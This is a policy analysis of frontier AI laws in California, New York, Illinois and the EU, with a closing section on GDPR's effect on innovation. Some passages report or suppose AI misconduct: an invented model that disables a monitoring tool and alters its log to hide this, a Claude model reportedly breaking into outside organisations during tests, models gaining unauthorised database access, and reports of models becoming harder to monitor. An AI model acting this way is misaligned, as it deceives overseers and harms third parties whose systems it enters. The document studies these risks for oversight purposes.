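The act defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Most duties fall on large developers, according to the statute as reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025). Smaller frontier developers must still publish a basic report when they release a frontier model, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The act's civil penalties apply only to large developers, so a smaller one that skips its report breaks the law but can't be fined under it.

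Most of the duties concern "catastrophic risk", which means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do one of three things:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- commit a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision";
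- evade the control of its developer or user.

This definition leaves out a common kind of misuse, cyberattacks in which a criminal closely directs the model. These attacks do not meet the second condition, however much damage they do.

### What a large developer must do

A large developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must explain how the company identifies dangerous capabilities, what it does when it finds them, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects the weights of unreleased models. It must also cover internal deployment, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The company must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification.

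The state can fine a large developer that breaks its own framework, a penalty that did not apply to the promises companies made to the White House in 2023. But the act sets no minimum standard for the commitments in a framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that a company could write that it does "essentially nothing" about these risks and still comply, or drop an inconvenient commitment by publishing an update.

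A company that did so would have to explain itself in public, which offers some protection. But companies still have an incentive to be vague, because it is much harder to show that a company broke a promise to take "appropriate measures" than a promise to run a specific test by a specific date.

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must list the model's intended uses, restrictions on use, languages and types of output. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results and the extent to which outsiders took part. The "system cards" that companies already publish with new models are enough if they contain this information, so the extra cost should be small. Companies may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but they must describe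 and justify what they removed and keep the full version for five years.

Giving a model to outsiders mainly for testing does not count as a release. Letting a few selected customers use it does.

A large developer sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally. It sends these summaries every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses.

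A developer must also report a "critical safety incident" to the office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The act recognises four kinds of incident:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
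- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Three of the four types of reportable incident require harm to have already happened. If a foreign government stole the weights of the world's most capable model, the developer would not have to report the theft under this act unless someone was hurt as a result.

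Whistleblower protection covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of such incidents. They may warn the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people within the company if they reasonably believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the act. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates. If an employee shows in court that a warning contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the warning. The act does not protect disclosures to journalists. Employees outside safety roles must rely on California's general whistleblower law.

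Penalties depend on severity, up to $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for them. The maximum is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company at the $500 million revenue threshold and a smaller share for the leading developers, so damage to a company's reputation probably matters more than the fine.

### An imagined release

Suppose a company called Larkspur has revenue of $3 billion in 2026. In January 2027 it starts training a model with 8 × 10²⁵ operations, and it later adds 4 × 10²⁵ of reinforcement learning, which trains the model by rewarding it when it succeeds at tasks. The act counts both stages, and the total of 1.2 × 10²⁶ makes this a frontier model, although the first stage alone would not have.

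Staff start using the model in April. On 10 June they discover that the model switched off a monitoring tool during ordinary coding work and altered the log to hide this. Larkspur releases the model in September.

| Event | What the public sees | What only the state sees |
|---|---|---|
| January: training starts | Nothing | Nothing |
| April: staff begin using the model | The framework's general account of how Larkspur manages internal risks | Periodic summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use |
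| 10 June: staff discover the deception | Nothing at the time; anonymised figures in a later annual report | An incident report by 25 June, if Larkspur decides that the event qualifies |
| July: a safety employee warns the Attorney General | Nothing at the time; anonymised figures in a later annual report | The warning |
| September: release | A transparency report with summaries of risk assessments and results | Nothing further |

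Under SB 53, the state receives no notice that training has begun, and Larkspur may publish its transparency report when it releases the model. The law therefore gives state officials no time to examine a model before the public can use it. The rule that the Commerce Department proposed in 2024 would have given federal officials up to six months' warning of a training run.

The outcome depends mostly on Larkspur's judgement in June. It has to report the deception only if the event shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, and its own staff make that assessment first. If they decide that the model was merely taking a shortcut, the office will learn of the event only if an employee disagrees and reports it. The whistleblower rules are therefore the main check on how companies apply the incident rules.

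### The first year

Outsiders can assess only part of how the law worked in its first year. Companies post their frameworks and transparency reports on their websites, but incident reports, internal-use summaries and employees' warnings are exempt from California's public records law. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised annual figures on incidents, and the Attorney General must publish them on employees' warnings.

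*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment in November, is the most detailed guide to putting SB 53 into practice. It calls the act "a critical first step" and says that more should follow. Some risks that were hypothetical when the act passed have now been documented. Models have exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. The report argues that California will need better ways to evaluate models, must ensure that it receives enough information about serious incidents, and will have to respond to the possibility of AI fully automating AI research.

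Ten months after the act took effect, the report still left some basic questions for California to settle, including which companies the policy should cover, how detailed a framework should be, and how officials should sort incident reports. Whether the law works depends largely on how much detail officials require in the frameworks. If they accept general statements, the Attorney General will have few specific commitments to enforce.

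Ziosi and colleagues also write that the approach empowers government bodies to verify companies' claims, but SB 53 does little to make that possible. The Attorney General can sue a company for making a false statement or violating its own framework, but needs evidence, and the act doesn't provide for inspections or audits. Americans for Responsible Innovation expects that without outside verification the state will enforce the law "only in fairly egregious cases".

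The list of gaps in *Trust but Verify* is more persuasive because its writers are not hostile to the law. Scott Singer, the lead writer, also worked on the California report that inspired the law. The later careers of people who worked on the paper also show how few people have the necessary expertise. One contributor has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, another Anthropic, and an adviser OpenAI. The state needs to hire people who understand frontier models, and it has to compete for them with the companies it oversees.

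### Capable models below the threshold

Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reported that Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish both said most Claude models of 2026 fell below the threshold. Their figure includes reinforcement learning, which SB 53 also counts, so these models stay below the threshold under the statute's method of counting.

What the company then owes depends on whether a duty follows the model or the developer. One model above the threshold is enough to make a company a frontier developer, but most duties apply only to its frontier models. For a model below the threshold, the position is this:

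| Duty | If the company has trained or started another model above 10²⁶ | If it has not |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Need not cover this model | Not required |
| Transparency report | Not required | Not required |
| Summary of risk from internal use | Not required | Not required |
| Incident report | Encouraged but not required | Not required |
| Whistleblower protection under SB 53 | Applies | Does not apply |

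Whistleblower protection still appears in the middle column because the act's whistleblower chapter defines catastrophic risk by reference to foundation models of any size, while the other chapter refers only to frontier models. An Anthropic safety employee could therefore be protected for warning about a model even if the company did not have to report to the state on that model, provided that Anthropic had trained, or started training, at least one larger model.

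Anthropic has probably trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, the law's threshold. A commenter in the backslashN thread guesses that Claude Mythos and Claude Fable exceeded it, that Opus 5.5 probably did too, and that several earlier Opus models did not. Officials may not know much more. In mid-2026 CSIS relied on Epoch AI estimates that put only three models above the threshold: Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5. It concluded that the law would in practice cover only xAI and OpenAI. All three models dated from 2025, and newer ones had already overtaken them.

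Companies may still publish the same documents for smaller models, as several did before the law existed, but they can stop. A misleading statement about a model below the threshold would probably not breach the act. IT之家 reported McCandlish as saying that relying on the 10²⁶ threshold alone had left the Hugging Face break-in outside the rules. SB 53's requirement of death or injury might have excluded it anyway.

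Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, creates another gap. SB 53 counts the computing used to train a model and to modify it later, but does not mention the computing used to train the larger model it learned from. A company could keep a very large model for internal use and sell only small ones distilled from it. It would still have to send the state summaries about the large model, but it might never have to publish a transparency report. An early version of New York's bill covered distilled models that cost at least $5 million to train. CSIS thinks legislators dropped the provision because developers could find other ways to make small models powerful.

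Newsom had warned of much the same problem when he vetoed SB 1047, but a year later he signed SB 53, which has the same compute threshold. Missing a capable model does less harm under SB 53, because the model is exempt from disclosure requirements rather than safety requirements. It still undermines the act's purpose of informing officials about the most capable models. The legislature acknowledged in the act's findings that smaller companies' models might one day need further legislation.

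There are several ways to repair the threshold:

- **Lower it.** Anthropic's proposed figure of 10²⁵ would have added about fifteen models to the three above 10²⁶, on the Epoch AI estimates that CSIS used. Companies with revenue below $500 million would still avoid most of the duties, so the burden on start-ups would be small. In time the lower figure would go out of date too.
- **Let officials add models.** The EU's AI Office can designate a model below its threshold. An early draft of SB 53 told the Attorney General to propose legislation if smaller developers became dangerous. The final act instead has the Department of Technology recommend changes to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and leaves the decision to the legislature.
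- **Count spending.** A bill in Michigan would cover a model that cost more than $5 million in computing if its developer had spent over $100 million on computing for models in the previous year. A rich company could not escape by training each model more cheaply.
- **Measure the model.** McCandlish wants regulators to consider what a model can do and how much AI is speeding up research. Developers could also use pretraining loss, which improves when training becomes more efficient. Kaplan discusses it as a way for companies to pace their own progress, but notes that it does not depend on reinforcement learning, so it would miss abilities that a model gains at that stage.

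The whistleblower chapter suggests another option: once a company has trained one model above 10²⁶ operations, the other duties could apply to all its foundation models above a lower threshold. That would cover most of the models at issue without requiring reports on every small experiment. It would not cover an efficient newcomer that had never trained a large model. For that case, a spending test or giving officials the power to designate models would work better.

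The Department of Technology must consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can verify that it does. These aims conflict with measuring capability, because a developer learns what a model can do only after training it.

### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, before California had finished SB 53. According to the Carnegie Endowment, that version would have barred the release of models that posed certain risks. The final text, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December, was much closer to California's. Illinois followed with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. Dunne (2026), writing for a regulatory research centre at George Washington University, sees the three laws as apparently coordinated, with shared definitions and a different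 addition in each state.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties fall on | Developers with a model above 10²⁶ operations and revenue above $500 million | The same | Shared scope, according to Dunne |
| Usual deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Deadline if there is an imminent risk to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Whistleblower protection in the act | Yes | No | Yes |
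| Outside checks | Company discloses whether it used any | Company discloses whether it used any | Independent audit every year |
| Main addition | First law of the three | Oversight office | Audit requirement |

A developer that operates in all three states has to meet the earliest deadline. If an incident qualifies under both New York's and California's laws, New York will receive the report up to 12 days sooner. New York's omission of whistleblower protection is harder to justify, since CSIS describes such protection as cheap and highly effective. The shared threshold also has a drawback, because a model that falls below it isn't covered by any of the three states' laws.

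Even think tanks that favour free markets disagree about these laws. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. The R Street Institute put the RAISE Act on its list of the ten worst state AI policies, which it introduced with complaints about paperwork and unclear reporting requirements. The text of the laws gives more support to AEI's position, because they mostly require large companies to publish and follow policies of their own choosing, and they cover few start-ups. Paperwork could become a larger problem if states' requirements began to diverge. President Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws did not stop these three, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*,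 and a bipartisan draft in Congress would make their combined approach federal law.

Illinois went furthest by restoring the outside check that California and New York had removed. Its law requires an independent auditor to review whether a developer is complying with its own policies (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the bill before it passed, according to *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* (Zimmermann, 2026). They already had safety frameworks, so an audit would cost them relatively little, and the bill would hold their large competitors to the same requirement.

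The Center for American Entrepreneurship's *America needs a consistent national approach to AI regulation* (2026) objects that no infrastructure exists, in Illinois or elsewhere, to carry out such audits credibly. This is a strong objection to relying heavily on the first audits, but a weaker one to requiring them, because few firms will train auditors for a service that nobody has to buy. The larger limitation is that the audits check a company only against its own policies. If Larkspur promised two days of testing for biological risks in its framework, an auditor could confirm that the tests took place and lasted two days, but the audit would not establish whether two days was enough.

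## The European Union's rules for general-purpose AI and the code written with developers

The European Union's AI Act lets officials demand documents from a developer, test its models themselves and order it to take a model off the market. The American state laws leave out these powers. The EU took more than five years to get from its first proposal to these powers. To keep the law from going out of date, legislators wrote the duties in general terms and left the technical detail to a code of practice, which outside experts drafted with developers and many others.

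### From proposal to enforcement

The Commission, the EU's executive, designed its 2021 proposal around the uses of AI, such as screening job applicants or running medical devices. Models with no particular purpose did not fit that design, and legislators added separate rules for them after ChatGPT appeared.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2021 | The Commission proposes the Act, without rules for general-purpose models |
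| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| December 2023 | Negotiators agree on a text that covers general-purpose models |
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models begin |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can enforce those duties |
| 2 August 2027 | Models already on sale before August 2025 must comply |

Enforcement began 44 months after ChatGPT's release. Negotiators took about 12 of those months to agree on the law, and the EU took another eight to finish it. Legislators chose to make the remaining 24 months a grace period, so faster lawmaking could have shortened the delay by less than half.

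The last date in the table, which comes from EUbusiness's summary of the rules, affects the very largest models. The three that CSIS counted above California's threshold all went on sale before August 2025, so their developers have until August 2027 to comply. Few customers are likely to be using those models by then.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026, mainly to postpone parts of it. It took effect six days before the rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to apply on 2 August. Those rules will now apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for systems that are part of a regulated product.

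The Omnibus's preamble attributes the delay to the late arrival of both the technical standards meant to tell companies how to comply and the national bodies meant to supervise them, which made compliance more burdensome than expected. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reported that by March 2026 only eight member states had told the Commission which office would act as their contact point, a step due the previous August.

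The Omnibus also introduced a ban, effective 2 December 2026, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit images of people without their consent. It weakened companies' duty to teach their staff about AI and enlarged the role of the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. According to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*, the office alone now oversees systems, such as chatbots, that a company builds on its own model.

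The postponement did not cover general-purpose models. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* noted, while the Omnibus was still being negotiated, that it did not directly affect the AI Office's powers over these models' developers. As of late 2026, the rules for general-purpose models are in force, along with the Act's bans and its labelling rules for chatbots and deepfakes. The high-risk rules, which were the core of the 2021 proposal, have not yet taken effect.

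### What a developer has to do

Every developer that offers a general-purpose model in the EU must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to firms that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Further duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning those whose capabilities could cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses such a risk.

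The first of those further duties, under the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 52*, is for a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or of learning that a model will cross it. Larkspur, the invented company in the discussion of California's law, planned a first training stage of 8 × 10²⁵ operations. If it meant to sell the model in Europe, it would have had to notify the Commission by about the time training began in January, eight months before release, but California would have received no notice.

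A developer can argue in its notice that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, and the Commission decides. The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts. After six months, the developer can ask for a reassessment if it has new reasons.

Under *Article 55* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), the developer must then test the model, including by attacking it, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Act gives little detail on how to do this. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, finished in July 2025, supplies the detail for companies that sign it. They write a safety framework, much as in California, and a safety and security report on each model. In the model report, the company explains to the AI Office why it considers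 the remaining risks acceptable, and includes test results, safeguards and any reports by outside evaluators. The report is due by the time the model goes on sale, and the company must update it at least every six months for its most capable models.

The European model report has far more detail than California's transparency report, but it goes to officials, and the public gets a summary at most.

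The Code's deadlines for reporting incidents depend on the harm. A company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious security breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Theft of a model's weights counts as a security breach even if nobody gets hurt, a case that California's definition doesn't cover.

The AI Office can check what it receives in several ways:

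- **Demand information.** A request must state its purpose and a deadline. The European Commission's *Article 91* allows a company's lawyers to answer for it, but the company remains responsible if the answer is false or incomplete.
- **Test the model.** The office can require access to a model and evaluate it, or appoint independent experts to do so.
- **Order changes.** It can require a company to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
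- **Fine the company.** The maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026).

With revenue of $3 billion, Larkspur could be fined up to $90 million in Europe, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

### What the AI Office has done with its powers

For the first year, the office could make requests of developers but could not compel them to comply. It held private discussions with developers, which it calls technical compliance dialogues, about how they assess and reduce risks. The European Commission's guidance page *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* still describes these dialogues as the "first tool of choice", with formal powers reserved for cases where they are not enough. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler,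 a lawyer whose firm represents model developers in Europe, described supervision in that year as very cooperative.

The office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce. They went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). Most questions concerned safety and copyright, and developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about their additional duties. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said some developers received no request because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them (Nemko Digital, 2026, *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests*).

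By then the office faced a harder case. In July OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, and Anthropic had disclosed that a Claude model had broken into three outside organisations during tests. The duties to report had been in force for almost a year, but Brando Benifei, who had steered the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI incident from a company blog post.

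In September a Commission spokesman warned that "in extreme cases" the EU could restrict, withdraw or recall models. This was the first time the Commission had publicly raised a recall in connection with actual incidents, according to Cornelißen (2026) in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. Constantin (2026), citing Euronews, reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that both companies handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. The Commission later asked how many incidents there had been, whether they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their security and risk assessment since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

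At the start of December, the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them that month or in January, according to anonymous sources cited by Bloomberg (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

These investigations may fail because the Act generally exempts research and testing before a model's release, and both incidents happened during tests. The Commission could answer that the fault lay in the companies' risk assessments, which, under its guidelines, should begin with a model's main training run. The exemption exists so that researchers can experiment without regulatory paperwork. That made sense when a failed experiment stayed in the laboratory, but the exemption is poorly suited to agents that can reach other people's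 computers during testing.

### A thousand participants and thirteen chairs

The AI Office began work on the Code in September 2024 with an online meeting of nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities, campaign groups and governments. It appointed 13 independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups to draft the text. They included Yoshua Bengio, Rishi Bommasani and Marta Ziosi, whose later reports on AI policy appear above. The chairs published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, took written comments on each, and met developers in separate workshops. The final version came out on 10 July 2025, ten weeks after the legal deadline.

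The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing is voluntary. A company that signs can use the Code to show that it complies with the Act, while one that refuses must still comply and has to convince the AI Office of this in some other way.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI all signed the Code, though Google warned publicly that parts of it might slow approvals or expose trade secrets. Meta refused, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond what the Act required. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and called the copyright rules an overreach. This suggests that xAI found other parts of the Code harder to accept than the measures against catastrophic risk.

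### Did developers capture the Code?

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that track corporate lobbying, argued in April 2025 that large developers had shaped the code through privileged access. Developers discussed the drafts with the chairs in separate workshops. Many campaigners, publishers and small firms were limited to large online meetings, where they could post questions and use emoji to vote for other people's.

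The unequal access is well documented, and legislators wrote part of it into the Act. Article 56 lets the AI Office invite developers to "participate" in drawing up a code, while civil society and academics may "support the process".

Whether that access weakened the Code is harder to establish. The treatment of large-scale discrimination is the clearest example of a change in the critics' favour:

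| Version | What a company had to do about large-scale discrimination |
|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Assess it, as one of the listed systemic risks |
| Third draft, March 2025 | Nothing; it moved to a list of further risks that companies could consider |
| Final text, July 2025 | Take it into account when looking for further systemic risks, and assess it in full only if it qualifies as one |

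Only four risks now require a full assessment in every case: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act objected that the code's third draft rewrote the law by making optional what they had meant to be compulsory.

The final text moved partway back towards the first draft, which would be surprising if developers had controlled the process. The change is also defensible, because discrimination usually happens when an employer or a bank uses a system to make decisions about people, and the Act's high-risk rules cover many of those uses. But the Omnibus weakened that argument by postponing those rules to December 2027.

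Others besides developers wanted a lighter Code. The US government lobbied against it in the spring of 2025, and the Commission was worried about European competitiveness, so the drafts could have changed as they did without the workshops. Other provisions are stricter than anything in California's law. For example, signatories must bring in independent outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or a proper search finds nobody qualified. The second exception is a weakness because the company is the first to judge whether its own search was good enough.

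The argument for involving developers in drafting is that rules don't protect anyone if companies can't carry them out. A drafter who has never tested a frontier model does not know how long a test takes, which results exist before release, or which records a company could produce on request. The AI Act offers some evidence for this argument. Its general-purpose rules had a usable code by the time they began to apply, and they have kept to their timetable. The EU postponed the Act's high-risk rules by at least a year. Companies had known their duties under those rules for two years, but the standards explaining how to meet them were unfinished.

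This defence justifies consulting developers, but not consulting them separately from everyone else. The chairs could have published minutes of the workshops, or let a few outside specialists attend, without losing the technical advice. The compliance dialogues now raise the same concern, because they are also private and spared some companies a formal request in August. The AI Office's rejection of OpenAI's and Anthropic's voluntary documents suggests that its officials have kept some independence from the companies.

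### How quickly the rules can change

The AI Office can revise the Code without a vote in Parliament, by convening experts, consulting and publishing a new version. It is supposed to review the Code at least every two years. The original Act took 39 months from proposal to entry into force, while the Code took a little over nine months from the first meeting to the final text.

The Omnibus weakens this contrast. The Commission proposed it in November 2025 and it took effect eight months later, in July 2026, so the legislature amended the Act about as fast as the experts had written the Code. The legislature faced a deadline and was mostly changing dates, which is easier than agreeing on how to test a model, but the Omnibus shows that the EU can pass a narrow amendment quickly when it wants to.

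How quickly the Code can be revised remains largely untested, because its first review is not due until the middle of 2027. Since the summer's incidents, the AI Office has used questions to press developers on containment. Virkkunen told the Scientific Panel in October that the first requests asked, among other things, whether developers run their models in environments the models cannot break out of. Officials can ask such questions immediately, but answering them does not commit a company to anything new or show its competitors what standard the office expects.

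A revision also needs the companies' consent, because a developer that dislikes a new version can decline to sign it and offer to prove compliance in another way, as Meta did in 2025. This limits how much stricter the Code can become unless the AI Office is willing to make compliance harder for developers that don't sign.

### Whether 10²⁵ still picks out the frontier

Legislators settled on a threshold of 10²⁵ operations in 2023, when only a handful of models came near it. Kumar and Manning forecast that a total of 103 to 306 models above that threshold will have been released by the end of 2028, including 45 to 148 above 10²⁶. They also consider a moving threshold, which covers any model trained with at least a tenth of the computing used for the largest training run so far. That threshold would cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year.

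If those 14 to 16 are a fair measure of the frontier, about 15 of the models above 10²⁵ at the end of 2028, or between 5% and 15% of the total, would be recent frontier models. The European threshold would then mostly identify models that were no longer at the frontier.

If the threshold moved with the amount of computing that rivals used, a company could not tell in advance whether the law covered its next model, because rivals keep those figures secret. A fixed threshold gives developers certainty, and when it is too low, the result is mostly extra paperwork. The Act and the Code reduce that paperwork by letting developers argue that a model is harmless and by requiring less for models similar to ones already shown to be safe.

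Missing a frontier model would be worse, and the European threshold has avoided this better than the American one. Many of the Claude models that fall below the states' threshold are probably above 10²⁵, since Anthropic expected that figure to affect its own models more than most competitors'. The Commission can still designate a model that falls below the European threshold. It can also change the threshold by a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation that takes effect unless Parliament or the member states object.

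So the 10²⁵ threshold works for deciding who must send a notice, but officials will need another way to choose which models to examine closely. The unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). If all the models that Kumar and Manning expect by the end of 2028 stayed on the market, a unit of that size would have three to eight models per person. The think tank Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 staff by 2030.

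Staffing also affects whether the threshold can be enforced, because developers measure their own computing use. In November 2026, Pour Demain and other groups wrote to European leaders that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify these declarations, starting with how much computing a company has used and what its tests found.

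## What data protection law and other cases show about rules and innovation

The frontier AI laws are too new for anyone to know how much useful work they have discouraged. Opponents of regulation therefore often point to older rules, especially Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which economists have studied since 2018. The evidence that the GDPR reduced innovation is fairly strong, although one of the best-known numbers is unreliable. But much of the damage came from features that the American transparency laws lack.

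### The case for restraint

Adam Thierer, a fellow at the R Street Institute, has spent decades arguing for what he calls permissionless innovation. In the institute's *Weekend Interview*, he defines it as "freedom as applied to technological innovation" and contrasts it with a "mother, may I" approach, in which inventors need approval before they start. According to the institute's *The high price of regulating AI*, he would let experiments go ahead unless a technology poses "a concrete, near-term threat", and would deal with specific abuses through specific laws.

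In testimony to Congress, Thierer (2025) described American technology policy as "try-first" and European policy as "regulate-first". He attributed America's lead in computing to Congress's decision in the 1990s to leave the internet largely alone. He worried especially about small firms, quoting Jennifer Pahlka, the founder of Code for America, that "paperwork favors the powerful", since companies with resources get through it and others do not. He argued that letting a patchwork of state laws develop during a race with China would be self-defeating.

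Few people in this camp oppose all oversight of frontier models. Thierer would put CAISI in charge of their safety and let Congress give it more money and authority. *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026), published by the libertarian Cato Institute, supports "light-touch regulation that addresses core concerns". The disagreement is largely about how much a rule costs and who pays for it.

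Europe's weakness in technology does not show whether privacy law holds back innovation, because Europe also differs from America in other ways. *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jia, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports that venture capital investment over the past decade averaged 0.2% of GDP in the EU and 0.7% in the United States. Since 2013, America has had 137 venture funds larger than $1 billion, and the EU has had 11. European start-ups would have struggled to match American ones under any privacy law. To find the effect of a rule, researchers need a comparison that removes such differences.

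### The missing apps

The GDPR took effect on 25 May 2018. A firm needs a legal basis, such as consent, to use personal data. It must state its purpose in advance, keep records that prove compliance, and let people see or delete what it holds on them. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps on Google's Play Store every quarter from July 2016 to October 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared around the time GDPR took effect, and the number of new apps per quarter then fell by 47%.

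The apps that disappeared accounted for about 3% of usage. The decline in launches mattered more, because the number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell by 40%, almost as much as the number of new apps overall. Developers evidently could not tell in advance which apps would succeed, so a rule that discouraged unpromising projects also prevented many successes. This is the best economic argument for permissionless innovation. Using a model of consumer demand, Janßen and colleagues estimate that the drop in new apps would eventually reduce the benefit users got from apps by about a third.

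The study has no control group, a weakness that Janßen and colleagues acknowledge. They tried to compare developers in the EU with those in six other countries. In the year after the GDPR took effect, 42% of the EU developers' apps disappeared, compared with between 38% and 50% in the other countries. They conclude that the GDPR affected developers everywhere, but a worldwide cause unrelated to the GDPR could also explain these figures.

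Oxford researchers Kollnig and Binns, in a reply published by the University of Oxford (2022), proposed Google's first large purge of outdated and low-quality apps as a cause of the decline in Play Store apps. More than 116,000 apps disappeared in a single day about two months before the GDPR took effect. Apple's store, which had always removed old apps, saw no comparable drop. Europe also generated less than 18% of the Play Store's revenue, so it would be surprising if a European law had made a third of the world's apps unprofitable.

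The reply makes the figure for disappearing apps unreliable, but it weakens the finding about new apps much less. Janßen and colleagues show that launches also fell by about half on Apple's store, which Google's purge cannot explain. They also surveyed 650 German app developers. One in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app that was already built. The survey is direct evidence of a chilling effect, though it doesn't show that the GDPR caused the whole decline.

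The estimate of lost benefit also leaves out most of the privacy protection the law was meant to provide. The share of new apps asking for at least one privacy-sensitive permission, such as access to a user's contacts or location, fell from about 50% to 44%, partly continuing an earlier trend. Janßen and colleagues do not put a monetary value on gains in privacy, and they present their result as a loss for policymakers to weigh against those gains.

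### Venture capital

Research on venture capital has a better comparison group. INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021) summarises a study by Jia, Jin and Wagman of venture deals from January 2014 to April 2019. They compared the change in Europe after the GDPR with the change in the United States, a method called difference-in-differences. Monthly deals in the EU fell by 26% relative to the United States. The drop was about 31% for ventures that relied heavily on data and 30% for those less than three years old.

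This method removes the effects of anything that affected both places equally, but it can overstate Europe's loss if investment moves from Europe to America. Suppose each would have had 100 deals without the law, and the law shifts ten from Europe to America. Europe then has 90 deals and America 110, which is an 18% drop relative to America, although Europe has lost only 10% of its deals and the total has not changed.

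A later study by some of the same researchers, *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jin, Leccese and colleagues, 2025), adds a third comparison, between industries that depend heavily on data and those that do not. The comparisons help separate the law's effect from a general slump in Europe, which would affect both groups of industries, and from a worldwide change in the fortunes of data companies, which would also appear in America. In the exposed European industries, financing rounds with American investors and no European ones fell by 19% relative to the comparison groups. An earlier draft, by Jia and colleagues, explains that foreign investors might react most because they are further from the ventures, which makes it harder for them to find out whether a start-up complies with an unfamiliar law.

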